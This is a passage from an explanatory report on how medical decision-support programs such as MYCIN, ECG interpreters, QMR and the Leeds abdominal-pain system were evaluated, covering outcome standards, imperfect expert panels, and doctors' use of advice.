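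This weakness probably helped the doctors more than the program. When a surgeon diagnosed nonspecific pain and did not operate, there was often no evidence to contradict him. If the program had suspected appendicitis in the same patient, it would have counted as wrong, perhaps unfairly. So the gaps in the evidence probably don't explain the program's lead.

### Nine programs and eight cardiologists

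An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Computers have interpreted ECGs since the early 1960s, and by the 1980s many ECG machines printed a diagnosis along with the tracing. Most evaluations compared the program's reading with a cardiologist's, so they could measure only how closely the two agreed.

Willems, Abreulima and colleagues (1991), in *The Diagnostic Performance of Computer-programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms*, compared nine programs with eight cardiologists on ECGs from 1,220 people. Of these, 382 were controls, and the rest had hypertrophy (a thickening of the heart muscle), damage from an infarction (a heart attack), or both. The researchers took the correct diagnosis from evidence other than the ECG. *Accuracy and reliability of using computerized interpretation of electrocardiograms for routine examinations*,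 from the Alberta Heritage Foundation for Medical Research, lists evidence that can be used this way, including heart surgery, autopsy, ultrasound images and measurements from a catheter inside the heart.

*Expert Knowledge for Computerized ECG Interpretation* (Kors, 1992), which describes work on one of the programs, reports that only the project's coordinating center knew the answers. Developers could run their programs on the cases and send in the results, but could not adjust the programs to fit the answers.

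| Median result | Programs | Cardiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Controls classified as normal | 91.3% | 96.0% |
| Left ventricular hypertrophy detected | 56.6% | 63.9% |
| Right ventricular hypertrophy detected | 31.8% | 46.6% |
| Anterior (front wall) infarction detected | 77.1% | 84.9% |
| Inferior (lower wall) infarction detected | 58.8% | 71.7% |
| All classifications correct | 69.7% | 76.3% |

In this study, the typical cardiologist missed less disease than the typical program and raised fewer false alarms, although the best programs nearly matched the best cardiologists. Because the true diagnoses came from evidence other than the ECG, the cardiologists could have done worse than the programs, as the surgeons in Leeds did, so their better performance is evidence of skill.

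Scores against an outcome standard are harder to interpret on their own. The typical cardiologist missed more than half of the cases of right ventricular hypertrophy. A careless reader can miss a sign in the tracing, but a diseased heart can also produce a normal ECG, from which nobody could diagnose the disease. An outcome standard counts both as errors. Other readers' scores help to separate them, because if some readers reliably make the diagnosis from the same tracings, the tracings must contain signs of the disease. MYCIN's 75% was also hard to interpret until the Stanford group compared the program with human prescribers.

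### The same programs under both standards

Researchers on the ECG project scored the programs on the same cases against both the outside evidence and a panel verdict that combined the cardiologists' readings. Kors plotted the two sets of results together, and the choice of standard affected which programs looked best.

Four of the programs in this comparison were statistical, trained on ECGs from patients with independently confirmed diagnoses. The others followed rules supplied by cardiologists. The statistical programs tended to do better when judged against the outside evidence, while the rule-based programs tended to do better against the panel. A hospital that had only the panel's verdict might have bought a program that followed cardiologists' rules over one that detected more disease.

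Kors argues that a program built from cardiologists' knowledge can be no more accurate than they are, whereas a program that learns from confirmed cases might surpass them. The first limit is probably less strict than that, because a program doesn't tire and applies its rules consistently, so it could outperform the cardiologists who supplied them. But it cannot easily correct a rule that all of them had wrong.

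The statistical programs did well, but the project's design may have favored them, according to a summary by CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service. Kors suggests one way this could happen, which is that almost every patient in a pilot study had only one disease. Statistical programs of the time sorted patients into a fixed set of categories and had trouble with combinations. In the full study, only 31 of the 1,220 people had both hypertrophy and an infarction. The project's participants recommended adding more patients with several diseases and with different degrees of severity.

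Despite these problems, Kors wanted evaluators to keep both standards because they answer different questions. Outside evidence shows how much disease a program can detect from the ECG alone. A panel's verdict shows whether cardiologists would accept the program's readings. Having both also lets evaluators check the panel itself. In the project's pilot study, the cardiologists' combined verdict was more accurate than any individual cardiologist or program. Finding this out required outside evidence, because if the panel's verdict had been the standard, it would have counted as correct by definition.

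### Where outcomes run out

Even in cardiology, outside evidence can settle only some questions. An ultrasound scan can show whether the heart muscle is thickened. An irregular rhythm is mainly a pattern in the ECG, so the usual check is another person's reading. Descriptive remarks, such as a nonspecific change in the shape of a wave, usually have no outside confirmation. According to the Alberta Heritage Foundation for Medical Research, most evaluations before 1990 relied on human readers for all three kinds of statement. Presumably it was easier to ask a cardiologist, although specialists had recommended outside evidence since the early 1970s as the only objective test for diagnoses such as infarction.

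When a decisive test exists, doctors give it mainly to the patients they are worried about, which can make an advisor look much better at detecting disease than it is. Suppose an advisor reviews 1,000 patients and suspects a disease in 200, of whom 100 have it. It misses another 40 cases among the 800 patients it considers healthy. Doctors perform a biopsy on all 200 suspected patients but on only 80 of the others, and find four of the missed cases. Among the patients who had biopsies, the advisor appears to have caught 100 of 104 cases (96%), but across all 1,000 patients it caught 100 of 140 (71%).

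Treatment can also make a correct warning look false. If an advisor warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and doctors act in time, the patient stays well. The Leeds group avoided this problem by not showing the program's answers to the surgeons. Overseers can do the same with a new advisor, but withholding its advice becomes harder to defend once there is good reason to think the advice would help.

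Nobody can see how a patient would have done on a different drug from the one they took. Researchers can instead randomly assign patients to follow either the advisor's treatment plan or the doctor's, and compare the two groups. But luck affects outcomes so much that the groups may have to be very large. Suppose that 20% of patients die on the right drug and 30% on the wrong one, and that the advisor chooses the right drug 80% of the time and doctors 70%. The death rates will be 22% and 23%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a trial would need about 27,000 patients in each group. If a later test could show which drug had been right for each patient, researchers could compare how often the advisor and the doctors chose correctly, and about 290 patients per group would be enough.

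The answer can also come too late to be useful. A treatment for high blood pressure may take years to show its benefits, and by then developers may have replaced the advisor several times. *Performance of seven ECG interpretation programs*, a more recent comparison, reports that the programs in earlier studies, such as that by Willems and colleagues, are no longer available. Those programs stayed in use for years, whereas a language model can be out of date within months. Overseers can use an earlier sign, such as a fall in blood pressure, but they have to trust that it predicts the outcome they care about.

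Outcomes can also depend on expert judgment in less obvious ways. In Leeds, a blood level of the enzyme amylase above a certain threshold could count as proof of pancreatitis, and somebody had to choose the threshold. Kors similarly points out that doctors had no standard definition of cardiac hypertrophy or of where an infarction lies. Expert judgment depends on outcomes too, since cardiologists' rules for reading ECGs ultimately come from studies that compared ECGs with other evidence. Thresholds and definitions still have an advantage over a panel's verdict on the advice, because experts can set them before anyone knows what the advisor will recommend.

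### Choosing advice to score

Overseers can reliably score advice against later facts if it makes a claim that could prove false, if they will learn whether the claim is true soon enough to matter, and if following the advice won't affect whether it is true. If following the advice does affect this, they need a randomized comparison or a period in which nobody acts on the advice.

| Kind of advice | What could settle it later | Can overseers score it? |
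|---|---|---|
| "This patient has appendicitis" | An operation, or the patient's recovery without one | Yes, though recovery is weaker evidence |
| "This patient will deteriorate within two days" | The patient's condition two days later | Only if doctors do not act on the warning |
| "Use this drug and not that one" | Outcomes in two randomly assigned groups | Yes, on average but not for each patient |
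| "This ECG shows an irregular rhythm" | Usually only another reading of the ECG | Mostly by expert opinion |
| "The operation is worth the risk" | Nothing, if it depends on what the patient values | No |

The last kind of advice often includes claims of fact. For example, whether an operation is worth the risk depends partly on how likely the patient is to survive it, and overseers can check an advisor's survival estimates against hospital records. They can ask the advisor to state such estimates separately and score those, even if they have to judge the final recommendation another way.

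Overseers should record the advice, and what would count as an error, before they know the answer. They should then choose at random which advice to check, including some that looks sound. In the biopsy example, suppose the 80 biopsied patients whom the advisor considered healthy had been chosen at random from all 800 such patients. The four hidden cases among them would suggest about 40 in total, and the estimated share of cases the advisor catches would fall from 96% to the correct 71%. If doctors had instead chosen the 80 patients who worried them most, nobody could make this correction without knowing how the doctors' worry related to the disease.

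Four cases are too few for a precise estimate. Finding four in 80 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 98 hidden cases among the 800, so the advisor might be catching anywhere from half to 90% of all cases. To narrow that range, overseers have to test more patients who seem healthy, which is expensive and, with a procedure such as a biopsy, hard to justify. For many conditions they could use a safer test, or contact a random sample of patients some months later. They also need to report how many patients' outcomes remained unknown, because the patients who can't be traced may be the ones who did badly.

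Random selection makes the sample representative of the advice that later facts can settle, but not of the rest. To learn something about the rest, overseers can have a panel judge both kinds of advice without telling the panel which is which. Suppose the panel approves some advice that later facts can settle, and 8% of it turns out to be wrong. Overseers could take 8% as a first estimate of the error rate in the other advice the panel approved. This estimate is probably too low, since experts have had less chance to learn from their mistakes on questions whose answers never become known.

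## What does a panel's score mean when the program is better than the panel?

When evaluators score a program by how often it agrees with an expert panel, they count every disagreement as the program's mistake. This does little harm if the panel is much more accurate than the program, because the program is usually wrong when the two disagree. As the program improves, a larger share of the disagreements are the panel's mistakes, but they still lower the program's score. A more accurate program can then score below a less accurate one.

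### How a better program gets a lower score

Suppose a panel answers a yes-or-no question about each patient, such as whether an infection needs treatment, and is right 85% of the time. Program A is right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent of the panel's, so it is just as likely to be wrong when the panel is right as when the panel is wrong. Both are right in 80.75% of cases (0.95 × 0.85) and both are wrong in 0.75% (0.05 × 0.15), so they agree in 81.5% of cases.

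Program B is right in only 85% of cases, but it repeats two thirds of the panel's errors, perhaps because its rules came from experts with the same training as the panel. The program and the panel give the same wrong answer in 10% of cases and are both right in 80%, so they agree in 90%.

| Share of all cases | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80.75% | 80% |
| Both wrong | 0.75% | 10% |
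| Only the program right | 14.25% | 5% |
| Only the panel right | 4.25% | 5% |
| Program's true accuracy | 95% | 85% |
| Agreement with the panel | 81.5% | 90% |

An evaluator who had only the panel's verdicts would choose program B, which makes three times as many errors as program A.

A perfect program would agree with this panel on 85% of cases, because it would disagree whenever the panel was wrong. Program A would therefore gain only 3.5 points by eliminating all its errors. A program can score above 85% only by making some of the same errors as the panel. An evaluator who knew that the panel was right 85% of the time could tell from program B's 90% that it shared some of the panel's errors, but one who took the panel's verdicts as the truth would see only an excellent score.

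For yes-or-no questions, the general formula is

program's accuracy = agreement + panel's error rate − 2 × (share of cases both get wrong)

This gives 81.5 + 15 − 1.5 = 95% for program A and 90 + 15 − 20 = 85% for program B. Besides the agreement rate, evaluators need to know how often the panel is wrong and how often the panel and the program are both wrong on the same case. If they know only that the panel is wrong 15% of the time, an agreement rate of 81.5% is compatible with any program accuracy from 66.5% to 96.5%. With more than two possible answers, the program and the panel can both be wrong and still disagree, which adds another unknown.

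### Correcting the score

If the errors are independent, evaluators can work out the overlap from the two error rates, and the formula becomes

program's accuracy = (agreement − panel's error rate) / (1 − 2 × panel's error rate)

For program A, this is (0.815 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 0.95. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* describes three published methods that correct medical test results in a similar way. They require independent errors and known values for the reference standard's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease it labels positive) and specificity (the share of people without the disease it labels negative).

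The correction depends heavily on the estimate of the panel's accuracy. If evaluators thought the panel was right 90% of the time instead of 85%, they would put program A's accuracy at 89%, and if they thought 82%, they would put it at 99%. Applied to program B, the formula gives 107%, which is impossible, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. But a program that agreed with the panel on 84% of cases would get a plausible 99%, even though its true accuracy could be 80% if it shared enough of the panel's errors.

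Errors in the reference standard can bias a score in either direction. According to *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, independent errors commonly make a classifier look worse than it is, while strongly correlated errors make it look better. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which a new test detects 80% of people with a disease and the reference test detects only 50%. If the two tests tend to detect the same people, with a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to detect 96%. Of every 100 people with the disease, the reference test detects 50, and the new test detects 48 of those 50. The new test also detects 32 of the 50 people the reference test misses, but the comparison counts those 32 as false alarms.

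The panel's errors matter less to evaluators who only want to know which of two advisors is better, with one exception. In simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference standard had a fairly limited effect on the estimated difference between two tests. The bias was strong only when one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference standard's and the other's were not. Programs A and B differ in this way. The ECG programs that followed cardiologists' rules also differed somewhat in this way from those that learned from confirmed diagnoses.

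Lehner (2015), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Automated Classification Systems Using Only Expert Ratings*, set out to measure systems that are more accurate than the experts rating them. Like Dawid and Skene, Lehner infers the experts' accuracy from how often they agree. The method then calculates how probable each answer is in each case and compares the system's answers with the most probable ones.

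Lehner tested this on simulated data with five possible answers and three raters who were each right 60% of the time. Their kappa was about 0.25, which evaluators would normally consider too low to be useful. With 200 cases, the estimates were still consistently within 10 percentage points of the system's true accuracy, even for a system that was right 90% of the time. With 50 cases and raters who were right only 40% of the time, the estimates were nearly useless.

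In a harder set of simulations, Lehner varied the difficulty of the cases and made some wrong answers more tempting than others. The raters then agreed more often than their accuracy justified, so the method overrated them and underrated the best systems. With raters who were right about 40% of the time, a system with 90% accuracy appeared to have about 60%. An evaluator could tolerate underrating good systems, since it would not lead anyone to trust a bad one. But Lehner's method requires independent ratings, and the simulations did not include a mistaken rule that the raters and the system had all learned. Such a rule would make the system look better than it is, as with program B. Lehner also warns against using the method on forecasts, which would include a prognosis, because an expert's opinion about the future does not measure the outcome the way a diagnosis measures an existing disease.

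Developers can also misjudge the highest score a program can reach. Many researchers who build language-processing programs assume that a program cannot score higher than the rate at which human annotators agree. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of this belief. They found six papers that stated it explicitly and none that cited evidence for it. They also found 20 systems, described in six other papers, that had scored above the human agreement rate. In one of these papers, on detecting deception in data from real trials, people did only slightly better than chance, and the program scored significantly higher than their agreement rate.

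This can happen because two annotators who are each right 85% of the time agree on only 74.5% of cases, while a perfect program agrees with either of them on 85%. A developer whose program reached 75% agreement might conclude that it could not improve, although it would still be making many mistakes. Some of the 20 systems may also have scored well by picking up the annotators' habits, as program B did, so beating the annotators' level of agreement does not prove that a program is more accurate than they are.

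### Different jobs for experts

The ceiling depends on the experts' role. Hripcsak and Wilcox (2002), in *Reference standards, judges, and comparison subjects*, distinguish three roles. Experts who produce the reference standard do the same task as the system, and the evaluators combine their answers into a standard. Experts who serve as judges look at the system's answer and say whether it is appropriate. Experts who serve as comparison subjects do the task so that the evaluators can compare their performance with the system's.

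The 85% ceiling applies when experts write the reference answers in advance, because a good idea they overlooked then counts as an error by the program. Experts who judge the program's answers directly can accept an idea they did not have, so an advisor better than they are can in principle score 100%, but they can also accept a bad idea because it sounds right.

In MYCIN's meningitis study, outside specialists judged both the program and, for comparison, Stanford's doctors. This design might not have revealed a superhuman advisor. A specialist who is right 85% of the time and shares two thirds of the panel's errors will agree with the panel as often as program B does. Program A would seem to be a worse prescriber than that specialist. This probably did not lower MYCIN's score much, since MYCIN presumably shared many of the specialists' errors. The effect might have been large for a program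 that had learned to treat meningitis in some other way.

*Reference Standards in Evaluating System Performance* (Miller, 2002), an editorial on Hripcsak and Wilcox's paper, argues that evaluators should use expert opinion as the standard only when they cannot find a reliable external one. Randolph Miller, who had led the INTERNIST-1 evaluation, gives an example of how experts can mislead. Someone uses a diagnostic program's profile of lupus to generate an imaginary patient with fever, joint pain, a rash and abdominal pain. A panel then decides that the best diagnosis is Lyme disease. Neither lupus nor Lyme disease should be the standard, because those findings do not establish any particular disease. A true expert would say so, but Miller observes that experts rarely do when consulted as experts.

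A panel that must always choose an answer will turn some guesses into reference standards, and a program that correctly reports insufficient evidence will then lose marks. Evaluators could let experts state how sure they are, but few do. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 318 studies that used expert panels and found that only about 5% recorded the experts' uncertainty about each patient. Some studies dropped the patients on whom the panel disagreed, which makes a test look more accurate than it is because those patients are the hard ones.

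Evaluators can also avoid part of the problem by claiming less. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental AI, discusses models that look for disease around the root of a tooth, which developers often test against experts' readings of the same X-rays. That standard is fair for claiming that a model finds what experts see on an X-ray, but inadequate for claiming that it detects the disease, because the experts and the model may both miss disease that the X-ray does not show. The review adds that a reference standard can be independent of the model and still be inaccurate. A three-dimensional scan is independent of the X-ray, but it detects only about 90% of the disease that a tissue examination would reveal. Similarly, it is correct to report that program A agrees with the panel 81.5% of the time, but wrong to call this its accuracy.

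### Diagnoses the experts had missed

*Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) used experts both to list reasonable diagnoses and to judge those the programs suggested. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases of actual patients. The researchers entered each case into four commercial programs (Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR), using the vocabulary each program's developer provided. Each program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and so did the group of experts.

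| Measure | Result across the four programs |
|---|---|
| Cases with the correct diagnosis | 52% to 71% |
| Suggested diagnoses that were relevant, on average | 19% to 37% |
| Diagnoses on the experts' list that a program also suggested, on average | Less than half |
| Relevant diagnoses that the experts had not listed, on average | About two per case |

No program was best on every measure. The programs made about two to four irrelevant suggestions for every relevant one, and Berner and colleagues concluded that they were suitable only for physicians who could tell the relevant suggestions from the irrelevant ones.

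The last result in the table bears most directly on superhuman advisors. On a typical case, each program suggested about two diagnoses that a group of experts had not considered but judged relevant when they saw them. If the researchers had scored the programs only against the experts' original list, they would have counted these diagnoses as mistakes. For example, if a program suggests 12 diagnoses, including two on the original list and two more that the experts judge relevant afterward, its relevance is 17% by the original list and 33% by the later judgment.

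One explanation is that the experts recognized good ideas they had failed to produce. This is plausible because it is much easier to check whether a named disease fits a patient's findings than to recall every disease that might. An expert who did not think of a rare infection may still know how it usually appears. The experts also rejected most of the programs' suggestions, so they were not approving them automatically.

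The other explanation is that the program's suggestions swayed the experts. Patients with difficult illnesses tend to have many findings, and a doctor who looks for evidence of a particular disease will often find some. It was also easy for the experts to call a diagnosis relevant, since they did not have to say it was correct or put a patient through tests for it.

Experts can reject most of a program's suggestions and still be wrong about every one they accept. Suppose a program makes 20 suggestions for each case that are not on the experts' list, and none is worth considering. If the experts are slightly too generous and accept one in ten, they will approve two per case, about as many as Berner and colleagues reported. Both would be mistakes, even though the experts would look discriminating for rejecting 90% of the suggestions.

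A follow-up analysis gives another reason not to treat the additions as a simple measure of quality. Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996), in *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, compared seven scores for each program across the same 105 cases. The relationship between the score for additional diagnoses and the score for relevance differed significantly from program to program, in strength, direction or both. If additional diagnoses were a straightforward sign of good reasoning, we would expect all four programs to produce more of them on the cases where their lists were most relevant. The researchers concluded that no single measure adequately describes such a program.

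Recognition probably explains many of the additions, since even a good group of doctors is unlikely to list every reasonable diagnosis for a hard case, but the average of two additions per case doesn't show how many. Evaluators could find out by mixing decoys into the lists, such as the program's suggestions for a different patient with similar complaints. If experts accepted 30% of the program's real suggestions and 10% of the decoys, up to a third of their acceptances could be due to generosity, and the rest would need another explanation. Evaluators could also check whether accepted diagnoses later proved correct more often than rejected ones. This would take many patients, because most of the diagnoses on even an excellent list are wrong.

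If the experts did recognize good ideas, they used knowledge they already had. They knew the diseases and had only failed to think of them. Judges would be less able to recognize a good suggestion based on a pattern no doctor had noticed, because it would not remind them of anything they knew.

### Reading the other answers first

MYCIN's evaluators may have benefited from suggestions too, since they could read the ten prescriptions before writing their own treatments. The evaluators' treatments averaged 69.9% in Letsinger's analysis, about 14 points higher than the Stanford faculty's. Most of the faculty were qualified to serve on the panel, so a difference in expertise doesn't obviously explain the gap.

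*The Problem of Evaluation* suggests that the prescriptions may have acted as "filters" as well as reminders, presumably by helping the evaluators discard poor options. The Stanford prescribers didn't have this help because none of them knew what the others had chosen. The nine treatments that Letsinger could not score account for only part of the gap, since the evaluators' average would have fallen only to about 62% even if none of the nine had received favorable marks.

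Reading the prescriptions could also have raised the evaluators' scores without improving their treatments. If all eight picked from the same ten options, they were more likely to choose the same ones, and an evaluator would approve of a treatment he had chosen himself. The group could have checked this by comparing the evaluators' own treatments with the organisms the laboratory identified, as it did for the prescribers. If the evaluators had missed fewer treatable pathogens than the Stanford faculty, that would have been some evidence that reading the prescriptions had improved their choices, although ten cases would have been too few to settle it.

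### Committing to an answer first

The safeguard is to have evaluators record their own answer, in a form they cannot change, before they see the advisor's. The MYCIN group could have waited to mail the prescriptions until each evaluator had returned his own recommendations. This would have taken longer, and the group already had trouble getting its forms back. Software can now easily hide the advice until the evaluator has submitted an answer.

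Researchers who test diagnostic methods call a similar problem incorporation bias. It arises when a panel sees the result of the test under study while deciding what disease the patient has. If the panel relies on that result, the test is partly being compared with itself. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens et al., 2013) reviewed 81 studies. In 23, the panel did not see the result of the test under study, and in 21, it saw all the available data. Two studies used staged unblinding, in which the panel made a diagnosis without the result and then a second one with it.

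Kellerhuis and colleagues looked at 318 studies from the following decade, nearly a third of which tested software, such as AI. They found that 18% of the studies showed the panel the result of the test being evaluated. They recommend withholding that result in general, but acknowledge that this may make the panel's diagnosis less accurate. The loss of accuracy will be greatest when the test is better than the panel, because the panel then has the most to learn from it.

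The order can matter a lot. Suppose we add program C to the earlier panel and programs. C is right only 70% of the time, and its errors are independent of the panel's. Suppose also that panel members who see a program's answer adopt it in half of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, whether or not it is right.

| | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program's true accuracy | 95% | 85% | 70% |
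| Agreement if the panel answers first | 81.5% | 90% | 64% |
| Agreement if the panel sees the program's answer first | 90.75% | 95% | 82% |
| Panel's accuracy after seeing the program's answer | 90% | 85% | 77.5% |

Program C scores slightly higher with a panel that has seen its answers than program A does with a panel that has not. But seeing program C's answers lowered the panel's accuracy from 85% to 77.5%, while seeing program A's raised it to 90%. The agreement score rises in both cases, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the panel has learned something or been misled.

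Staged unblinding can show whether experts recognize good advice that they had not thought of, if evaluators keep the experts' answers from before and after they see the advice and later learn the truth in enough cases. Suppose experts at first disagree with an advisor in 100 cases, then adopt its answer in 40 of them. If the advisor was right in 32 of those 40 cases but in only 15 of the other 60, the experts could recognize good advice. If it was right about equally often in both groups, something other than the quality of the advice persuaded them. The experts in Berner and colleagues' study also listed diagnoses before they judged the programs' additions, so a study of that kind could apply this test to diagnoses.

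Experts who write down an answer before seeing the advice may be reluctant to abandon it, so some who reject good advice may be defending their earlier opinion. Evaluators can measure this effect by randomly assigning some experts to answer first and others to judge the advice without answering. If the second group accepts much more of the advice, the evaluators still need to check whether the additional advice was good, because experts who did not commit to an answer may be more open-minded or just easier to persuade.

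### Settling the disagreements

Answering first protects the panel's verdicts from the program's influence but does not make them more accurate. In the table above, program B still beats program A by 8.5 points. To correct the ranking, evaluators have to find out who is right when the panel and the program disagree.

They do not need to settle every case to do this. The difference in accuracy between a program and a panel is

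program's accuracy − panel's accuracy = (share of cases where only the program is right) − (share where only the panel is right)

Program A's accuracy exceeds the panel's by 14.25 − 4.25 = 10 percentage points, and program B's equals the panel's. When a program and the panel agree on a yes-or-no question, both are right or both are wrong, so those cases do not affect the difference in accuracy. Evaluators can therefore calculate the difference without estimating the panel's accuracy or the errors it shares with the program.

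Evaluators can also settle a random sample of the disagreements. Program A is right in about 77% of its disagreements with the panel. If evaluators settled 50 of them and found the program right in 39, the 95% confidence interval for its share would run from about 64% to 88%. That would show that the program was more accurate than the panel, provided that the disagreements they could settle were typical of the rest. It would not show how accurate either was, because the sample would leave out cases where both made the same mistake.

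The evaluators need later facts, or other evidence that does not depend on the same expertise, to settle the disagreements. A second panel can repeat the first panel's mistakes even if it isn't told which answer came from the program. Suppose it does so in half of the cases where only program A was right, and judges all the other disagreements correctly. It will then side with program A in about 7.1% of all cases and with the first panel in about 11.4%. Program A will appear to be about four percentage points less accurate than the first panel, when it is actually 10 points more accurate.

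## Did good test results lead to better decisions by doctors?

Advice helps a patient only if a doctor receives it and follows it when it is right. The blinded panel rated MYCIN at 65%, slightly above the best of the Stanford faculty, but the program never entered routine clinical use. Some later programs reached doctors, whose decisions usually improved, though sometimes by much less than the quality of the advice would have allowed.

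### Why MYCIN stayed off the wards

The Stanford group planned from the beginning to test MYCIN on hospital wards, but *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the 1984 book, says the group never did. The group retired the infectious disease rules in 1978, the year before the blind comparison was published.

The chapter's reasons have more to do with using the program than with the quality of its advice. A consultation usually involved 50 or 60 questions, and the number grew as the group added rules. The doctor had to type the answers, and few doctors at the time wanted to type anything. Some of the answers were already stored on other computers in the building, but the group decided that connecting the machines was not worth the expense for a research program. A doctor who knew the crucial fact had to wait for MYCIN to ask for it. It was easier to phone a specialist. The program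 also took the role of the expert, with the doctor asking a machine for help, and the builders found it hard to get this accepted in medicine.

Edward Shortliffe told Scientific American that unrealistic expectations had been a major problem for medical AI in the 1970s and 1980s. He also said that electronic records are hard to combine because they may use different terms.

These explanations come from people who built MYCIN, and they reflect better on the program than the possibility that doctors would have distrusted its advice. Without a trial on the wards, nobody can say how much doctors would have distrusted it. But the group did act on its explanations in ONCOCIN, a later program for cancer treatment, where it tried letting doctors state their own plan first. The program interrupted only if it rated the doctor's plan significantly worse than its own. Doctors typed less and didn't have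 to ask for help. Their task also changed from requesting advice to deciding whether an objection was sound.

MYCIN's builders assumed that doctors would not accept advice they could not examine, so they let users ask for the rules behind it. But none of the three formal studies tested whether reading the rules helped doctors tell good advice from bad.

### Rescued and spoiled diagnoses

*Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) measured how doctors' own diagnoses changed after they consulted one of two diagnostic programs, ILIAD or QMR. The 216 participants came from three American medical centers that had played no part in developing the programs. A third were faculty members in internal medicine, a third senior residents and a third fourth-year medical students. After some training, each worked through nine difficult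 cases based on real patients. For each case, they ranked possible diagnoses, consulted one of the programs, and then made a second ranked list.

The correct diagnosis was on the first list in 39.5% of cases and on the second in 45.4%. That gain of about six percentage points is the difference between two larger numbers. Consultation rescued 232 cases, in which the right diagnosis appeared only on the second list, and spoiled 117, in which it appeared only on the first. One participant's data were lost, which leaves 215 people with nine cases each, so we can fill in the rest:

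| | Right after consultation | Wrong after consultation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 647 | 117 | 764 |
| Wrong before | 232 | 939 | 1,171 |
| Total | 879 | 1,056 | 1,935 |

After consulting the program, participants corrected 20% of their wrong diagnoses and gave up 15% of their right ones. On these figures, a doctor who already had the right diagnosis took a considerable risk by consulting it. Across all cases, corrections were twice as common as losses (12.0% against 6.0%), partly because participants started with more wrong diagnoses than right ones.

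Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the programs. People who reconsider a hard case sometimes change their minds, for better or worse, and Friedman and colleagues had no comparison group that reviewed each case a second time without a program. But second thoughts alone would not explain why the quality of the lists improved by 0.45 standard deviations with QMR and by 0.20 with ILIAD, even though ILIAD covered 920 diseases and QMR only 623. Students improved more than residents and faculty did.

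The participants also rated their confidence in their unaided diagnoses. Confidence was only weakly related to being right (a rank correlation of about 0.11), and among the residents the relationship was not statistically significant. They were more often underconfident than overconfident, but in 17% of cases they were confident and wrong. If doctors consult a program only when they feel unsure, they will not consult it in cases like these.

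### Who gets good advice

A program's advice also varies in quality from case to case. Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs (1999), in *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*, studied how this variation affects doctors. They gave 108 physicians, mostly internists and family doctors, written cases to diagnose with QMR's help. The cases came in three sets of eight, which differed in difficulty and in how good QMR's information was likely to be. The physicians did better on the easier cases and on those where QMR could provide better information. They were more likely to choose the correct diagnosis when QMR displayed it, even when it also displayed irrelevant suggestions.

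This suggests that QMR reminded physicians of diseases they would otherwise have overlooked. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers recorded only the answers physicians gave after using QMR and so could not report how many diagnoses the program corrected or made wrong. Patients whose findings point clearly to one disease are also easier for both the program and the physician to diagnose, and sorting cases by difficulty probably corrects for this only in part.

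A later experiment, reported in *Clinician Performance and Prominence of Diagnoses Displayed by a Clinical Diagnostic Decision Support System* (Berner, Maisiak and colleagues, 2003), recorded what the doctors saw. The researchers trained 70 residents to use QMR, gave them access for two months, and then set each of them four rare or atypical cases. The residents wrote down their diagnoses, used QMR however they liked, revised their lists, and saved the last screen they had viewed, which gave the researchers 272 usable records. In every case, a skilled user could get QMR to put the correct diagnosis among its top 20 suggestions.

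QMR was less likely to display the right disease prominently for residents who had not already thought of it, and they were the ones who most needed help. The program's list depended on which findings the user entered, and a resident who suspects a disease will presumably enter the findings that point to it. The resident and the program therefore tended to be wrong on the same cases, even though QMR's knowledge came from the medical literature and not from the resident. An evaluation in which experts enter the findings would miss these correlated errors.

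The residents mostly kept their first diagnoses. When they did change them, the change was more likely to be for the better if the right disease was among QMR's first ten suggestions. We would expect this if they partly deferred to the list whether it was good or poor, so it is weak evidence that they could tell the difference.

Language models depend on their users in a similar way. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* reports a 2026 study by Schramm and colleagues in which 12 doctors, four specialists and eight in training, read brain scans. The model was more accurate when more experienced readers described the scan to it, but those readers gained less from its help. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, by Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, reports another 2026 trial, in which beginners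 benefited. That is useful for training and for patients, but a beginner can improve just by copying a better advisor, so it does not show that the beginner would notice the advisor's mistakes.

### The computer, the form or the feedback

The largest early trial with real patients tested the Leeds program for abdominal pain. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) covered 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors in eight British centers. It compared a baseline period with a later period in which the doctors had the system.

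| Outcome | Baseline period | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Surgical team's diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Appendix already perforated, among patients with appendicitis | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Decision that delayed necessary surgery or endangered the patient | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The fall in deaths could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.34), but the other improvements were too large for chance to explain. Operations that found nothing requiring emergency surgery also fell, from 313 a year to 174, so it is unlikely that surgeons caught appendicitis earlier simply by operating on more people.

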